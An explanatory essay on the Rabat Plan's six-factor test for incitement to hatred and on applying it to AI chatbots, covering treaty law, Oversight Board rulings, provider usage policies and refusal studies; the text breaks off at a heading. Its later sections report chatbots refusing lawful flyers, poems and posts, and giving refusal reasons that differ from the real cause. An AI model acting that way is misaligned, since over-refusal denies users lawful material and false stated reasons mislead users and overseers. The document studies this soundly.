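# The Rabat Plan of Action's incitement test and hateful text written by AI models

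## Article 20(2) and the six-factor test of 2012

The Rabat Plan of Action is a set of recommendations on how states should treat incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted it in Rabat, Morocco, on 5 October 2012. Its best-known paragraph lists six factors for deciding whether a statement is grave enough to be a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm. The experts had human speakers in mind, such as politicians, religious leaders, broadcasters and people handing out leaflets. Ten years later the public began to use chatbots that write fluent text about almost any group on request, and it is not obvious how many of the six factors still apply when no person chose the words.

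### The treaty clause and its neighbour

The Plan interprets one sentence of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1966 and in force since 1976. Article 20(2) says that "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination ...". Somebody must advocate hatred of a group, and the advocacy must amount to inciting others to discrimination, hostility or violence. A hateful tirade that carries no risk of inciting anyone falls outside the clause, as does a call to violence that has nothing to do with nationality, race or religion.

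Article 19 of the same treaty protects freedom of expression, and its third paragraph sets the conditions on which a state may limit it. Lawyers call these the three-part test. A restriction must have a basis in law, in wording precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. And it must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, has read this last condition strictly. In *Shin v. Republic of Korea*, a decision cited in ARTICLE 19's *Prohibiting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2012), it required the government to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". (ARTICLE 19, in capitals, is a London free-speech organisation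 that took its name from the article.)

Article 19(3) permits a state to restrict speech, while Article 20(2) obliges it to do so. In a 2011 draft of General Comment 34, a commentary on Article 19, the Committee reasoned that acts covered by Article 20 are so extreme that a state could restrict all of them under Article 19(3) anyway. Article 20 adds the obligation to prohibit them by law. A statute against incitement therefore has to satisfy both articles, and a government cannot use Article 20(2) to avoid the three-part test.

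The Committee had already taken this position in *Ross v. Canada* (2000). Malcolm Ross, a schoolteacher, lost his teaching post over anti-Semitic books and interviews. He complained that Canada had violated his freedom of expression, but the Committee found no violation. ARTICLE 19 identifies four considerations in the decision: the context, Ross's intent, his position as a teacher, and a causal link between his statements and the "poisoned school environment" that Jewish children experienced. Much of the later test appears in outline in this decision. But the Committee's reasoning on causation was thin, because it thought it reasonable to anticipate the link and did not analyse the facts behind it. By 2012 the Committee had issued only three decisions on Article 20(2), two on complaints against Canada and one on a complaint against France, and had taken a different approach in each.

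States can meet the requirement that incitement be "prohibited by law" without making it a crime. The drafters chose the phrase as a compromise, and the Committee's General Comment 11 of 1983 requires only "an appropriate sanction", which could be an award of damages or, as in Ross's case, removal from a post. Other treaties set different requirements, so the same statement can be covered by one and not another. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination requires states to criminalise all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority, even without incitement. The American Convention on Human Rights also requires criminal offences, but only for incitement to "lawless violence" or similar action. The European Convention contains no comparable duty to prohibit, although its court accepts that states may need to restrict hateful speech.

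Whom Article 20(2) protects is also disputed. The text lists nationality, race and religion, but not sex, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity. The organisation ARTICLE 19 argues for reading the list as open because other articles of the Covenant guarantee equality on many more grounds, courts treat human rights treaties as "living instruments", and national practice has already gone beyond the three grounds. The plain wording counts against this reading, and as of 2012 the Committee had not ruled on the point. The dispute matters less because states can already protect other groups under Article 19(3) if the restriction passes the three-part test, though the open reading would require them to do so.

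Not every party has accepted the duty, even for the three listed grounds. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not authorise or require any law or other action that would restrict speech or association protected by the US Constitution and laws. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may not punish someone for advocating violence unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee took the view that the duty to prohibit advocacy of hatred belongs to customary international law and that states may not opt out of it by reservation. The Rabat experts encouraged states to remove reservations to human rights treaties generally. The United States has kept its reservation, which matters here because many of the companies that build the leading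 language models are American.

### Two opposite failures

The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), includes the Plan as an appendix and sets out the complaint behind it. People whose speech reaches the level of Article 20 escape prosecution, while authorities use vague incitement laws to persecute members of the minorities those laws exist to protect, and others fall silent as a result. The experts called this pattern "pervasive" but gave no figures. They also described the case law as "scarce and ad hoc", so the finding rests on what the participants and the background studies could report from each region.

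A high threshold most directly addresses the abuse of vague laws. The experts reasoned that the broader a national law's definition of incitement, the easier the law is to apply arbitrarily. Limits on speech must also remain the exception "as a matter of fundamental principle". A court that must make findings on the speaker's intent and the probability of harm has less room to convict a dissident for an unwelcome remark.

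The threshold does much less about impunity. The experts attributed the small number of cases to inadequate legislation, to victims who lack legal help or do not know that they can go to court, and to distrust of judges. A list of factors cannot fix these problems, and a high threshold might even give a reluctant prosecutor a reason not to act. To address impunity, the experts proposed other measures, including independent courts, legal assistance for minorities and systematic collection of data on incitement offences.

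The experts also worried about the abuse of blasphemy laws. They wanted states to repeal these laws because they stifle debate and often serve to persecute religious minorities and atheists. Article 20(2) protects people who hold a belief rather than the belief itself, and freedom of religion includes no right to a religion "free from criticism or ridicule".

### From the workshops to the text

The Plan grew out of a seminar that OHCHR held in 2008 on the links between Articles 19 and 20. Four regional workshops followed in 2011, in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago, and participants compared the findings at a closing meeting in Rabat on 4 and 5 October 2012. About 45 experts and more than 200 observers took part in the series. States could attend as observers and bring experts from their capitals, but did not negotiate the text. The Rabat meeting included three UN special rapporteurs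 (independent experts with a mandate on a particular subject), a member of the committee that monitors the racial discrimination convention, and a representative of ARTICLE 19.

Much of the test's structure comes from ARTICLE 19. In 2009 the organization drew up the Camden Principles on Freedom of Expression and Equality with a panel of international lawyers. At the end of 2010 it held a one-day meeting with Columbia University that produced a preliminary threshold test for Article 20(2). It presented this proposal at all four regional workshops and revised it after participants criticized it. The final version, in ARTICLE 19's 2012 policy brief, has six parts in the same order as the Plan's, with nearly the same headings.

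The two versions differ in scope and in their treatment of intent. ARTICLE 19 wanted courts to apply the test to every incitement case and to use criminal penalties only for the worst of them. The Plan proposes the test for "expressions considered as criminal offences". ARTICLE 19 also suggested that a definition of intent should require that the speaker purposely engages in advocacy of hatred, purposely targets a protected group, and knows that the consequences will or might occur in the ordinary course of events. The word "might" would include something close to recklessness, which the same brief expressly excludes. The Rabat experts did not adopt this definition and said only what falls short of intent.

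### What the key words mean

Footnote 5 of the Plan takes its definitions from principle 12 of the Camden Principles. It defines both "hatred" and "hostility" as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation towards the target group". "Advocacy" requires an intention to publicly promote hatred of the group. "Incitement" refers to statements about national, racial or religious groups, where the statements create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against their members.

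These definitions can rule out a statement before anyone applies the six factors. Dislike, prejudice and mockery fall short of detestation. Advocacy requires intention and publicity, and incitement requires imminent risk, so a statement that lacks any of these does not meet the definitions. The footnote does not define "discrimination" or "violence", but ARTICLE 19's brief does. It defines discrimination as a distinction or exclusion, on grounds such as race or religion, that impairs the equal enjoyment of rights, and violence as the intentional use of force or power that causes, or is highly likely to cause, injury, death, psychological harm or deprivation. Unlike the footnote, the brief treats hostility as hatred that shows itself in action. This is probably the better reading for a clause about inciting people, since it gives a court something to look for besides a feeling. None of these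 definitions binds a legislature; the Plan recommends them as material on which national laws can draw.

### The six factors

Under paragraph 29, incitement to hatred must refer to "the most severe and deeply felt form of opprobrium", a phrase that goes back to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990). The paragraph then gives six factors for judging severity.

1. Context. A court places the statement in the social and political situation in which the speaker made and spread it. The setting affects how likely the words are to incite anyone, and it can bear directly on intent and causation.

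2. Speaker. The court considers the position or status of the person or organisation in society. Their standing with the particular audience they are addressing matters most.

3. Intent. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, because Article 20 is about "advocacy" and "incitement" and not about the mere distribution or circulation of material. The experts also required a "triangular relationship" between the subject of the speech act, its object and the audience, which in plain terms means the one who speaks, the group spoken about and the people listening.

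4. Content and form. The court examines how provocative and direct the speech was, along with its form and style. It can also look at the nature of the arguments and the balance between them.

5. Extent. This factor takes in the size of the audience, the public or private nature of the speech, the means of spreading it (a single leaflet, a mainstream broadcast, the internet), and how often and in what quantity it went out. It also includes whether the audience had the means to act on the incitement.

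6. Likelihood, including imminence. Incitement is an "inchoate" crime, which means that the offence can be complete even if nobody carries out the act. The court must still find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting actual action against the group, and the causal connection should be "rather direct".

The factors overlap. Context is partly evidence of intent, a speaker's standing affects the likelihood of harm, and an audience's means to act could be considered under likelihood as easily as under extent. Paragraph 29 does not weight the factors, although Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"*, a summary of the test, treats all six as necessary for a criminal offence. Speech that falls short of a crime may still justify a civil claim or an administrative sanction, or may call for no sanction. Even for speech that meets the threshold, the experts wanted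 criminal penalties only as a last resort.

### How much authority the test has

The Plan is expert guidance that no state has signed or ratified. Paragraph 29 is modestly worded: "it was suggested" that a high threshold be sought, and a six-part test "was proposed". The Plan's legal weight comes from the treaty clause it interprets and from the institutions that have since taken it up.

The UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression has recommended that states adopt the Rabat Plan's interpretations of human rights law, in a passage reproduced in the Carter Center's collection of legal standards. The UN's detailed guidance for field staff on its hate speech strategy, also excerpted there, uses the Rabat factors to determine whether incitement is severe enough to be criminal. A report to the UN Human Rights Council on relations between religious communities cites the Plan as well. The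 idea was not unique to Rabat, as a special rapporteur's 2012 report to the General Assembly also identified elements for deciding what reaches the threshold of Article 20(2).

The European Court of Human Rights has also referred to the Plan, for example in *Mariya Alekhina and Others v. Russia* (2018), which arose from Russia's prosecution of members of the band Pussy Riot. Such references show that judges find the Plan useful, but they do not make it binding. The Strasbourg court decides cases under the European Convention, which has no equivalent of Article 20(2), and it can use as much or as little of the Plan as it likes. In the title of *The Rabat Plan of Action*, Parmar (2015) calls the document "a critical turning point" in international law on hate speech. That fairly describes the Plan's influence on how UN bodies talk about incitement, but the treaty that contains Article 20(2)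 has not changed.

The Network for Religious and Traditional Peacemakers' *Muscat Plan of Action* (2026) is a newer document with a similar name, but it does not change the Rabat test. It came out of consultations that the network ran with the UN's genocide-prevention office. *Launching Event of the Muscat Plan of Action* (2026), a concept note from the UN Alliance of Civilizations, gives its launch as 11 June 2026 at UN headquarters. The plan is about mediation, education, early warning and counter-narratives, with traditional and Indigenous leaders in the main role. It recommends that these leaders learn to tell speech that merely offends from speech that could be incitement to violence, but it gives no criteria for doing so and does not mention the Rabat Plan. Its definition of hate speech, taken from the UN's 2019 strategy, is also far wider than Article 20(2), since it covers pejorative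 language about people on the basis of their identity whether or not the words incite anyone.

At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that artificial intelligence was intensifying hate speech and asked states to make digital platforms more accountable, according to UN News' *Hate speech spreading 'faster than ever', warns UN chief*. He proposed no new legal threshold, and he warned against using the fight against hate speech to extinguish free expression. The follow-up has taken a similar approach. *'Peace begins in our hearts'* (2026), by the Emirati news agency WAM, reports that a forum in Muscat in November 2026 ended with a framework for 2027 to 2032 built on cooperation, training and communication. The 2012 text remains the one to use for distinguishing lawful from criminal speech.

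### How a chatbot produces text

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Given a request, it calculates those probabilities, picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer, called the output, is complete. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. It usually trains the model further on examples and ratings of answers, so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests in whole or in part. Another business or person, the deployer, may build a service on the model and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. A system prompt might restrict a chatbot to questions about a bank's products, or have it play a character in a game. Providers also write system prompts for their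 own chatbots. The user, who normally does not see these instructions, adds a request and perhaps some documents. All of these people influence the output, and usually none of them has read it before it appears on the user's screen.

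## From criminal courts to companies and their chatbots

Article 20(2) binds states, while a chatbot's provider, deployer and user are usually private parties. The six factors are advice for judges deciding whether someone committed a crime. Anyone applying them to a chatbot must argue both that private companies should follow standards written for governments and that standards for what people post online also suit text that a company's software writes on request. Human rights bodies were making the first argument well before chatbots, and at least one institution decides cases on that basis. The second argument is newer and much less settled.

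### Why a company would use the test at all

The usual starting point is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises them as a framework for identifying, preventing, mitigating and remedying human rights abuses connected with business. They are voluntary, so ignoring them does not in itself break the law. Some companies have publicly committed to them, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, did in its 2021 human rights policy.

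The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says in its study of model refusals, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, that two of the principles are particularly relevant to model providers. Under Principle 23, a company should look for ways to honour international human rights when national law conflicts with them. Under Principle 19, a company's responsibility extends to harm it is linked to through a business relationship. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, the model's provider keeps some responsibility for what the bank's customers can and cannot get the chatbot to write.

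The Guiding Principles contain no test for hateful speech. David Kaye, an American law professor who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, linked them to the six factors. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, Kaye (2019) set out the factors as guidance for states and said they should also carry weight when companies act against speech. This role is looser than in paragraph 29 of the Rabat Plan, where the factors mark the threshold for a crime. A court can imprison someone whose speech meets that threshold, whereas a company can delete a post or decline a request, and may have good reasons to do so for text that no court would punish.

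Other parts of the legal framework carry over to companies unevenly. A company can meet the three-part test's requirement of precision by publishing specific rules and following them. Kaye explains that the authority restricting speech must also justify the restriction, so the speaker need not prove a right to speak. For a chatbot, this would mean that the provider should be able to explain a refusal and the user should not have to explain the request. Article 19(3)'s closed list of legitimate aims is harder to transfer. A company may want to avoid a topic because it embarrasses advertisers or frightens business customers, and neither reason is on the list. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, use human rights law as their benchmark for chatbots but accept that companies have business considerations and their own freedom of expression.

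Companies also have no equivalent of a trial. A judge hears witnesses and both parties before ruling on intent or the probability of harm, while a moderator may have only the post and some account data. This seems a good reason for companies to be cautious about what they conclude from the six factors, but a weaker reason to drop them, because companies will make decisions anyway and would otherwise rely on standards they invented. The UN's announcement of Kaye's report called on companies to give up "standardless policies and inconsistent enforcement" (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *New UN report provides companies with roadmap for tackling online hate*, 2019).

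One of Kaye's points matters more for chatbots than it did for social media. Article 20(2) is aimed at the person whose advocacy amounts to incitement. Someone who passes on examples of hatred to report on them or raise awareness is not an advocate in this sense, and no provision of human rights law permits a state to silence that person. Many people ask chatbots for hateful text for similar reasons, including teachers, journalists, novelists and people who build filters for it. A rule based only on the words will treat all of them like the propagandist who asks for the same paragraph.

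### A Facebook post under the six headings

The Oversight Board's rulings show what company decisions look like when these standards are applied seriously. Meta set up the Board to review individual content decisions on its platforms, and the Board's rulings on those decisions bind the company. *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022) concerned a Facebook post from the war between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. The regional government's communication office published the post on 5 November 2021. It encouraged the national army to "turn its gun" on the group around Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, urged soldiers to surrender and warned that those who refused would die. Meta eventually removed the post, and the Board agreed. The facts and findings can be sorted under the Rabat headings.

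The context was a year-old armed conflict in which investigators had documented abuses by both sides, including killings of civilians, torture and sexual violence. Three days before the post, the prime minister had declared a national state of emergency. On the day of the post, nine opposition groups, including Tigray's ruling party, formed an alliance to remove him. The speaker was a ministry of a regional government that was a party to the war, and its page carried Facebook's badge of authenticity. Meta cited the speaker's influence when it explained to the Board why safety should outweigh other considerations.

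The Oversight Board had less direct evidence on intent than on any other factor. It invited the page's owner to submit a statement and received none. When it applied Meta's rule against statements of intent to commit serious violence, it relied on its view that others could reasonably read the post as a call that might incite or encourage violence. A court applying the Rabat test would also have to find that the speaker meant to incite, although the post's official source and explicit wording would help a prosecutor.

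On content and form, the post was direct, naming a target and an action and threatening death for refusal. The Board also concluded that any value the post had in informing residents about coming violence did not justify leaving it up. The extent was considerable. The page had about 260,000 followers, and the post drew more than 300,000 views, though fewer than 1,000 shares. It reached armed people who could act on it. On likelihood, the Board found a high risk that the post could lead to further violence. Its standard for moderation in conflicts, a "reasonable probability that the content would succeed in inciting violence", nearly matches the wording of the Rabat Plan's sixth factor.

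The Board applied the Rabat test not just outside the courts but also to threats against soldiers and political leaders, although Article 20(2) concerns hatred of national, racial or religious groups. It decided the case under Meta's policy on violence, so its reasoning about severity did not depend on a protected group. This suggests that the factors are useful for judging dangerous speech in general, but a company can use them without applying Article 20(2).

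The decision also shows how hard it is to judge such posts quickly. Two reviewers who spoke Amharic, the language of the post, left it up. A team of specialists that Meta had convened for the Ethiopian crisis then reached the opposite conclusion, and Meta removed the post after it had been online for about two days. Meta had the speaker's name and follower count, the post's view count and people who knew the war, yet the first reviewers still made the wrong decision by the Board's standard. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, usually with none of this information.

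In an earlier Ethiopian case, the Oversight Board reviewed a user's post alleging that ethnic Tigrayan civilians had taken part in atrocities in the Amhara region. Meta had removed the post and then restored it, and the Board required Meta to remove it again. This case directly concerned an ethnic group, but the user did not call for violence the way the regional ministry later did. Meta could not verify the allegations. The Board acknowledged that true reports of atrocities can save lives, but reasoned that unsubstantiated claims about civilian perpetrators raise the risk of near-term violence. It also accepted that speech can cause harm through a "gradual build-up of effect", and gave the Rwandan genocide as an example.

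The Rabat experts wanted a "rather direct" causal connection between the speech and the harm, which is hard to show when hatred builds up over thousands of posts and no single post has caused the violence. It would be unfair to imprison one author for the combined effect, but a company controls the whole flow of posts and can reasonably take that effect into account. Model providers are in a similar position, since one model may produce many short texts for different people. They therefore have a reason to look at overall patterns in what their models write, though this doesn't make any particular output an act of incitement.

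### Whose right a refusal touches

A chatbot's refusal of a request is less clearly an interference with freedom of expression than Facebook's removal of a post, because the person who asked has not yet said anything in public and can still write the text themselves. If a refusal is not an interference, the case for applying Article 19 and the Rabat test to it is much weaker.

Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, called the question unexplored territory at a symposium summarised by The Future of Free Speech (2023), an American think tank. But he thought Article 19 most likely protects AI-generated content. The article covers the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas, and does not restrict how they are created.

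In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026), law professor Evelyn Aswad builds a fuller argument on those three verbs. She argues that people have a right under the global standard to seek and receive information of any kind, including the output of a generative AI system. If they then share the output as part of their own speech, the right to impart protects that as well. A government that restricts outputs must therefore satisfy the conditions of Article 19(3), just as it would if it restricted books. For companies that offer general-purpose services, Aswad relies on the corporate responsibility to respect human rights set out in the Guiding Principles.

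Because the right belongs to the person who asks, this argument doesn't depend on whether a model has rights. The right would be affected in the same way if the answer came from a library. But the argument applies less strongly to private refusals than to censorship laws. A government ban removes an output for everyone under its jurisdiction, while a user refused by one provider may still have many other sources, including competing chatbots, so the interference could be slight. It becomes more serious if the large providers all refuse the same things, or if a restriction in one model carries over into many products built on it.

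Marco Bassini, a constitutional lawyer at Tilburg University, reaches a similar conclusion from American and European law. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) first looks for a speaker behind the output. The speaker need not be human, because American and European courts protect the speech of corporations, but it is hard to identify one. The output cannot be attributed to the programmers, because the system infers from data how to respond and can depart from anything they put in. Treating the system itself as the speaker is difficult under the European Convention, which gives freedom of expression to "everyone" and requires an applicant to the Strasbourg court to be the victim of a violation.

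Bassini therefore considers the rights of listeners rather than speakers. In the United States, scholars such as Cass Sunstein and Eugene Volokh have argued that a law limiting what a model may produce also limits what citizens may read, whether or not a person wrote it. For Europe, Bassini draws on *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). A Turkish court had blocked all of YouTube because of ten web pages, and three law professors complained that they could no longer receive or share information there. The block was not aimed at them, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted them as victims and found a violation. On this reasoning, a user who loses access to lawful outputs could have a complaint against the state even though the outputs have no speaker.

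Constitutional lawyers distinguish coverage from protection, and Bassini claims only coverage for AI output. Speech is covered if a restriction on it has to pass the usual constitutional review, and protected if the restriction fails that review. A state can therefore prohibit defamatory or otherwise illegal outputs if it justifies the measure. The same holds for incitement to hatred, even if hateful output counts as "expression".

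Aswad and Bassini agree on most of this but differ mainly on whether to treat the user as an author. Bassini leaves users' prompts out of the analysis, arguing that users are less able to shape the public sphere, while Aswad gives users who share an output a right to impart it. Aswad's approach is more useful for hateful text. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a leaflet against a religious minority, edits it and hands out copies outside a place of worship. That person has exercised the freedom to impart and can be held responsible for abusing it. Treating the user only as a listener leaves out the person Article 20(2) is most likely to reach.

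No international court has tested either argument. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, calls it "still debated" whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression, and notes that the Strasbourg court has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its guidance note proposes considering how far a person directed the system or left it to run automatically; the design choices behind the system and the reasons for them; the substance of the expression, given that an output draws on both the prompt and earlier texts; and how closely the output matches what the user originally intended. Under this approach, someone who dictates every point of a speech and asks for better grammar would have a strong claim to protection, while the claim would be weak for an automated account that posts thousands of messages without anyone reading them.

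The argument from the listener also makes the safeguards of Article 19(3) easier to apply to chatbots than the prohibition in Article 20(2), which is awkward for the Rabat test. It lets output count as expression without a speaker, so the safeguards apply. But Article 20(2) requires advocacy, which is intentional by definition, and a listener's right to read a text cannot establish intent.

A provider may claim that its own freedom of expression is at stake too. Bassini recounts that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court found that platforms make expressive choices when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the First Amendment covers those choices. American providers could argue that deciding what their model will write is at least as expressive. If they are right, a US law forcing them to answer would face constitutional review, as would a law forcing them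 to refuse. The provider should then still respect the user's right to receive information under the Guiding Principles, but no court would enforce it.

### Providers' rules and the groups they protect

Providers' usage policies for their models usually include a rule on hateful content. On 8 January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech collected the policies of six chatbots: AI21 Labs Chat, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Coral and Inflection's Pi. They found that none matched the standard in Articles 19 and 20(2). The hate-speech rules did not specify precisely which groups they protected or what harm justified the prohibition. The researchers judged these rules more restrictive than those of social media platforms, although a chatbot does not automatically publish its answers.

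Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* quotes one example from that period, a Google rule against generating "content that promotes or encourages hatred". The rule includes something like the advocacy in Article 20(2) but omits the listed grounds and the incitement requirement. It would therefore cover a rant against tax inspectors that no one but the user will read. A provider need not copy a criminal statute, but users cannot tell from a rule like this which requests it prohibits.

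A company's rule may protect more groups than the three in Article 20(2), or it may not say which groups it protects. These two problems are easy to confuse. Human rights law offers some support for the longer list. Kaye adopts the open reading of Article 20(2) that the organisation ARTICLE 19 favoured in 2012, and adds that international standards now cover disability, sexual orientation, gender identity, migrant status and albinism. A special rapporteur cannot amend a treaty, but a provider that names disability or sexual orientation in its rule can cite a UN expert's reading in support.

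Failing to name the groups is harder to defend. Open wording in a prohibition on speech leaves users unable to tell how far the prohibition extends, which is the problem that the requirement of precise and public rules is supposed to prevent. The Covenant's own equality clause also ends with the open words "other status", but that clause gives people rights, so its open wording extends protection to groups the drafters did not think of.

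A long list of protected grounds can also produce odd results if nobody checks severity. The grounds that Kaye recites include political opinion. Harsh words about a party's supporters are part of ordinary political life, and a rule that treated them like words about a persecuted minority would restrict a great deal of lawful speech. One of the prompts that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama used to test chatbots concerned the claim that white Protestants have too much power in the United States, which involves race and religion and so falls within the three treaty grounds. Another concerned the claim that transgender women should not take part in women's tournaments, which involves a ground the treaty does not mention. Neither claim is incitement in itself. The protected ground determines whether a rule can apply at all, but it does not measure how dangerous the text is.

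By October 2025 the wording had not become much clearer. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) reviewed eight providers and found their hate speech rules generally vague and not tied to explicit legitimate aims. It also found a change in emphasis at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which indicated efforts to accommodate different viewpoints and reduce refusals.

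The Oversight Board notes that many providers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, also tell users not to violate local law. This rule looks harmless where the local law satisfies the three-part test, but it can indirectly affect protected groups where the law does not. In a country with a blasphemy law, for example, it could make a religious minority's account of its own faith a breach of the provider's terms. Principle 23 of the Guiding Principles is meant to address this kind of conflict.

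### What chatbots have refused in tests

Usage policies set out what is prohibited, but a model's behaviour depends on its training and any filters around it, so researchers have to measure refusals directly. Most measurements so far concern lawful but controversial speech. They can show how far refusals extend to speech below the Article 20(2) threshold, but not how reliably a model refuses real incitement.

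In a February 2024 study, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama scored five chatbots' answers to 28 prompts about "soft" hate speech, which they defined as statements that may hurt members of a group but are not intended to harm and do not count as incitement under international law. Some prompts asked for the main arguments behind a controversial claim, and others asked for a Facebook post for or against it. The chatbots complied with 94% of the requests for arguments but only 39% of the requests for posts, and overall they refused more than 40% of the prompts. They also tended to write for one side of a dispute and not the other. This is a worse sign than a high refusal rate, because a consistent rule about harmful form would affect both sides.

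The researchers described the prompt evidence as anecdotal. With 28 prompts, a few topics have a large influence on the result. A refusal might also come from a rule on something other than hate speech. The numbers describe models from early 2024, which are long out of date. The gap between the chatbots' responses to requests for arguments and requests for posts is the more durable finding. A list of arguments informs the person who asks, while a Facebook post is ready for an audience. The chatbots apparently reacted to that difference before anything had been published, although some would argue that limits should apply at publication.

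Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also considered how the Rabat factors would apply to chatbots. They thought the extent of dissemination was probably less worrying than for social media, and that the other five factors did not change as obviously. The second claim seems hasty, because the speaker and intent factors concern a person with a position in society and a purpose, and it is far from clear who that person is when a model has produced the words.

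The October 2025 study was larger. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts on political debate, human rights, misinformation and elections, for a total of 512. Outright refusal had become rare, except in Alibaba's Qwen3, which refused systematically. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral AI responded most openly, and xAI's Grok 4 received a perfect score on the prompts. Most models still produced abstract arguments more readily than social media posts written from a user's point of view.

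The researchers found modest evidence of what they call soft moderation, where a model writes the requested text but adds arguments against it. This is a smaller interference than a refusal, because the user still receives the material. It can annoy somebody who asked for a one-sided speech for a debating contest, but it resembles the less restrictive measures that the necessity condition favours. It may not reduce harm, however, because a user can delete the additions before posting.

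The study also ranked the models by "free-speech culture", with scores from 65.2% down to 21.9%. The ranking combines the prompt results with openness about training, published policies, support for media literacy and several other factors, so it doesn't measure refusals alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second because of these other factors, although the models from Meta and Mistral AI were more open in the prompt test. The Future of Free Speech campaigns for freedom of expression, and its choice of what to count reflects that. A group concerned with harassment might reward different behaviour. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to companies' design choices, because they think the training data are unlikely to vary much. That may be right, but they could not check it because, as they report, no provider discloses its datasets.

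In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models reflect national laws that forbid criticism of those in power. The researchers chose five places where such laws are actively enforced (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where they are absent or unenforced (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they picked four leaders or institutions and used seven prompts about each. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for text that justified or satirised violence against the authority. The researchers ran every prompt five times on ten models from six providers. Technical failures reduced the possible 14,000 responses to 13,524.

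For the flyers and poems, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive places and 34% about restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences. These are the refusal rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
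| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Google's two Gemini models differ as much as models from rival companies do, so the provider's published policy is a poor predictor of what a particular model will refuse. The national pattern also isn't inevitable, since three of the models in the table have almost no gap between the two groups of countries.

The other prompts showed no such gap. Models refused 41% of the opinion requests for both permissive and restrictive places. They refused 94% of requests for text about violence for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones, so they almost always refused even a satirical poem. The Rabat test would distinguish such a poem from a real call to kill someone, because it considers form, intent and the probability of harm. These models applied something closer to a ban on the subject. The targets were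 leaders and institutions, so the result doesn't apply directly to text about ethnic or religious groups.

Models also refused flyers more often than poems in nearly every comparison. This fits the earlier gap between arguments and Facebook posts. The prompts and methods differ too much to combine the figures, but in all three studies, models refused more often or complied less readily when the text was closer to public use.

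The Oversight Board warns against trusting the reasons models give for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the law against insulting the monarchy, although the query came from Australia through servers mainly in the United States. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or Charles III. A model generates its explanation of a refusal like any other text, so the explanation may have nothing to do with the cause. This is a serious defect for a user who wants to contest a refusal, because the requirement of notice depends on the stated reason being the real one.

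These numbers have several limits. The researchers used only English and reached the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters switched off, so the rates may differ in the apps that most people use. They also counted some evasive answers as refusals, such as a satirical poem with no criticism in it or a balanced reply to a yes-or-no question. Their automatic classifier agreed with human reviewers in 97% of a test sample, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the main gap. The Board does not claim to know the cause. The selection of places might explain part of the gap, because ten is a small sample and the restrictive places differ from the others in more than their speech laws. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, even though the Board classed it as permissive. This suggests that political sensitivity in the training data or in company decisions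 may matter as well as the law.

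## Context the model can and cannot see

Whether a refusal is justified depends partly on where and when people would read the text, which refusal rates don't measure. The Rabat Plan covers time and place under context, the first of its six factors, which also bears on intent and causation. A speaker who calls a minority "invaders" the day after a riot against it almost certainly knows how the neighbours will take the word, and those neighbours are more likely to act than they were a month earlier.

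### Questions for a court

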